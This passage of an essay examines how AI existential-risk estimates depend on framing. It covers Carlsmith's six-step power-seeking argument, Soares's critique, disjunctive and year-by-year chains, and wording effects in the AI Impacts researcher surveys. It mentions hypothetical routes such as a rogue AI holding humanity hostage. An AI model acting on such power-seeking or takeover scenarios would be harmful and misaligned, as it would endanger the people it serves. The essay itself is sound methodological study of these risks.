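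Using Carlsmith's six steps does not necessarily produce a low estimate. Lifland used them and got 30%, about six times Carlsmith's figure. He put the chance of any catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%, so he thought the six steps covered most of the risk.

### Soares's list for survival

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the result depends on which outcome is broken into required steps. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%. With three steps, the product is 12.5%, and with six it is 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided the question.

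| Number of steps, each at 50% | Chance of catastrophe if catastrophe needs every step | Chance of catastrophe if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Soares gave an example of a list of conditions for survival. Humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem must be fairly easy, and AI researchers must take the danger seriously and be competent at dealing with it. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were not his own.

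Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance is 22.5% plus half of the remaining 77.5%, or about 61%. The 22.5% figure is right only if every future that lacks even one of the conditions ends in disaster.

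Carlsmith's list has the same limitation, and he calls his estimate a lower bound. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

Soares recommends listing the requirements for each outcome and then reconciling the lists. A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe through his six steps, and 22.5% for survival through Soares's three conditions, has about 72% left for futures that neither list covers. The forecaster's overall estimate depends mostly on how those futures turn out, which neither multiplication estimates.

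### When a list makes disaster look likely

A list of different routes to disaster should raise estimates, because the routes are alternatives joined by "or". In experiments, naming possible illnesses raised their total judged probability. A vivid story about an engineered virus or a hacked power grid may also make disaster seem more likely, even if the reader learns nothing new about AI.

Adding routes can also correct an omission. The 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog leaves out misuse of AI, to which he gives an 8% chance. If the two don't overlap, adding them gives 10.6%, about four times his original estimate. Harms points to other missing routes, such as a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage or a gradual loss of influence as humans struggle to compete.

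Forecasters who round small risks up can overestimate the total. Suppose someone adds ten far-fetched and independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.1%, but writes 1% for each because a smaller number feels falsely precise. The routes then add almost 10% to the estimate instead of about 1%. The public's estimates of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and supplied examples, which suggests that people could be rounding up by much more than a factor of ten.

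One writer has proposed the name "reverse multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a high total in this way. The writer notes that people rarely add up such a list. More often, someone calls the case for disaster "disjunctive" and leaves the audience to imagine a large total, so nobody can check the individual numbers. As with the original fallacy, the mistake lies in the parts, and a long list gives the right total if each route's probability is accurate and the forecaster allows for any overlap.

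### Ninety-nine per cent a year for a century

A chain joined by "and" can also exaggerate the danger if its steps are requirements for survival. Harms's year-by-year example shows this: a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. The result depends heavily on how long each period is.

| Length of each period | Periods in a century | Chance of catastrophe if each period gets 99% |
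|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10 | 10% |
| One year | 100 | 63% |
| One month | 1,200 | Over 99.99% |

A person who answers 99% for every period is responding to the form of the question. The chance of surviving one year should be much closer to 100% than the chance of surviving ten years, and the chance of surviving one month should be closer still.

Repeating the same answer also ignores that each year of survival is evidence that the system is safe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is permanently safe, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone each year. Humanity's chance of surviving the first year is then 99%, as in Harms's example. But the chance of catastrophe over the century is only about 10%, because a dangerous system would almost certainly kill everyone within that time, and there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

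After 67 years of survival, the chance that the system is dangerous has fallen to about 1 in 10,000, so the right answer for 2093 is about 99.999%. A forecaster who still says 99% is making the same mistake as one who ignores the unknown tennis player's early wins. That mistake makes her final victory look too unlikely, but here it makes catastrophe look too likely because the chain leads to survival.

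Harms was not defending the figure of 63%. He used it to illustrate his objection to the blogger's "outside view" of each step.

### Carlsmith's reply to both complaints

Shortening the list can hide how many things have to happen, as Carlsmith warned. He gave Soares the example of a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. That outcome requires several unlikely events, and anyone estimating its probability should consider them separately.

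Carlsmith thinks each argument has a true degree of "conjunctiveness", which a good list of steps shows without exaggerating. If one underlying cause would make several steps more likely, the forecaster should make that cause a step. For Trump's nomination, the forecaster would estimate how likely he is to be an unusually effective campaigner, then allow for the chance that he wins without being one. The same method gives the correct 15% for the tennis player, because the forecaster first asks whether she is exceptional.

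He also sketched a two-part AI argument, in which a forecaster estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to consider catastrophe likely if it arrives. This deals with some of the correlation, because a single judgment covers several claims that would probably be right or wrong together. But it also illustrates Carlsmith's warning about short lists, because the forecaster still has to consider whether safe systems are hard to build, whether someone will release unsafe ones, and whether the world could recover, without a list as a reminder.

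Soares agreed that some outcomes need many things to happen and others can come about in many ways. He and Carlsmith disagree about whether survival or catastrophe has more requirements. Carlsmith explains what a good list of steps should do, but the two would need to settle their disagreement about AI before they could agree that a particular list was good.

### Carlsmith's appendix

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument in three ways. One version has three steps to catastrophe instead of six. The other two list ways things could go well, any one of which is enough to avoid the catastrophe.

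| Version | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps to catastrophe | 65%, 35%, 20% | About 5% chance of catastrophe |
| Three ways to avoid it | 35%, 65%, 80% | About 95% chance of avoiding it |
| Six ways to avoid it | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | About 95% chance of avoiding it |

All three agree with his original estimate of about 5%. This isn't good evidence against a framing effect, because he didn't produce each set of numbers independently. He wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities consistent. Every number in the two positive versions is exactly 100% minus the matching number in a negative version, so their results had to agree.

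He also adjusted the three-step version to fit. His original list gives an 80% chance of strong incentives to build the systems if they become possible, and a 40% chance that, given those incentives, the systems are much harder to make safe. Multiplying these gives 32%. The shorter list drops the step about incentives and gives 35% for the difficulty of safety, which is slightly higher because safety could also be hard without strong incentives.

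If Carlsmith had a habit of giving middling answers, it could have shown up as a higher estimate on the shorter list. Six steps at 61% each produce his original estimate of about 5%, while three steps at 61% would produce 23%. His three answers are instead equivalent to about 36% each. A forecaster who adjusts correctly for the length of a list would show this pattern, but so would one who already had 5% in mind and chose numbers to match.

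Soares also objected that the positive versions do not fix the original problem. They turn a chain of requirements for catastrophe into a list of alternative ways to survive, so middling probabilities still make survival look likely. Carlsmith said he had written them mainly to address a different bias. Some people think scepticism is a virtue and give low probabilities to whatever claim they read, so he wanted a version in which the claims were hopeful.

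Soares tried a similar check on himself. He had reached 77% with three steps and guessed that quick answers to Carlsmith's six would give a lower result. They gave 69%, which was lower, as he expected, but he knew what he was looking for. He also gave two of the six steps 100%, so he showed no general reluctance to use extreme numbers.

Carlsmith suggested that someone could also expand the argument into many more premises, but he did not try it. An independent test would give each version to people who had not seen the other versions.

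### Different questions about extinction

The closest thing to such a test on AI researchers is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts did not use chains of steps, but it gave different groups of researchers differently worded questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 2022 and 2023. All the questions in the table were about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

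| Cause named in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI systems is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. But the researchers who read the more specific question gave higher answers. Naming the loss of control may have brought a particular story to mind, which would fit the worry that vivid routes to disaster raise people's estimates.

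The 100-year limit also made the question more specific, but it did not raise the answers. The median stayed at 5% and the mean was slightly lower. This suggests that naming a cause matters more than just adding detail.

The doubled median may overstate the effect, because a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10% if most people answer in round numbers. The means differed by 4.8 points in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question, and by 3.2 points in 2023. The 2023 difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 difference alone would be inconclusive.

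Answers to another question in the 2023 survey suggest the opposite. Researchers imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. The average for the general extinction question was much higher, at 16.2%, even though "extremely bad" covers more outcomes and the researchers were told to assume that the technology would exist. Seeing the good outcomes listed and having to divide the 100% among them too may have lowered the answers. The median was 5% for both questions, so the difference in averages came mainly from people who gave high probabilities.

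AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses how similar the answers to these four questions were. That is fair if the aim is to show that the typical researcher gives extinction at least a 5% chance. But a change of wording that doubles the median is still important to someone worried about bias in a 5% estimate.

Differences between groups of people can be far larger than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from an audience at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the general question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so their answers are weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

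AI Impacts published a newer round of its survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so even these results were nearly two years old when they were published. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median for the general extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers still disagreed widely, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 1% and 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

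Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% for the three extinction questions combined, almost the same as the mean for the general question. The wording may still have mattered, however. In 2023, combining the three questions in the same way gives 16.6%, close to the 16.2% for the general question, because the higher answers about losing control and the lower ones about the next 100 years nearly cancel out.

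### All tasks or all occupations

The surveys found a much larger difference on questions about automation. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be possible, whether or not anyone chose to do it.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
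|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the date for occupations was decades later each time. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as a framing effect, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

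One possible cause of the delay is an effect close to unpacking. Before the researchers judged all occupations together, they judged when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Full automation is a conjunctive event because it requires every occupation to be automatable, and these questions drew attention to occupations that could delay it. If the examples caused the delay, then a list made a conjunctive event seem less likely even though the researchers estimated it directly, without multiplying probabilities.

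The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people judging tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of the others may have thought more about physical work, or estimated when employers would actually replace people. Researchers could isolate the effect of the examples by asking half of a group about all occupations before the questions about particular jobs, and the other half after them.

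A wording effect this large could change an estimate built from a chain of steps. Suppose the first step is that machines will be able to do all human work by 2070. That step's probability would be above 50% based on the 2023 survey dates for tasks, but below 50% based on the survey's dates for occupations. If a similar change of wording cut Carlsmith's first step from 65% to 40%, his overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. Neither survey date applies directly to his first step, which is easier to satisfy because the systems he describes have to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power.

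The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the 50% point calculated from their answers was 34 years away. A simple pull towards 50% would not explain this difference, because it would leave a judgment of 50% unchanged. Carlsmith's first step is also a probability by a fixed date, the format that produced the later forecasts, but Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.
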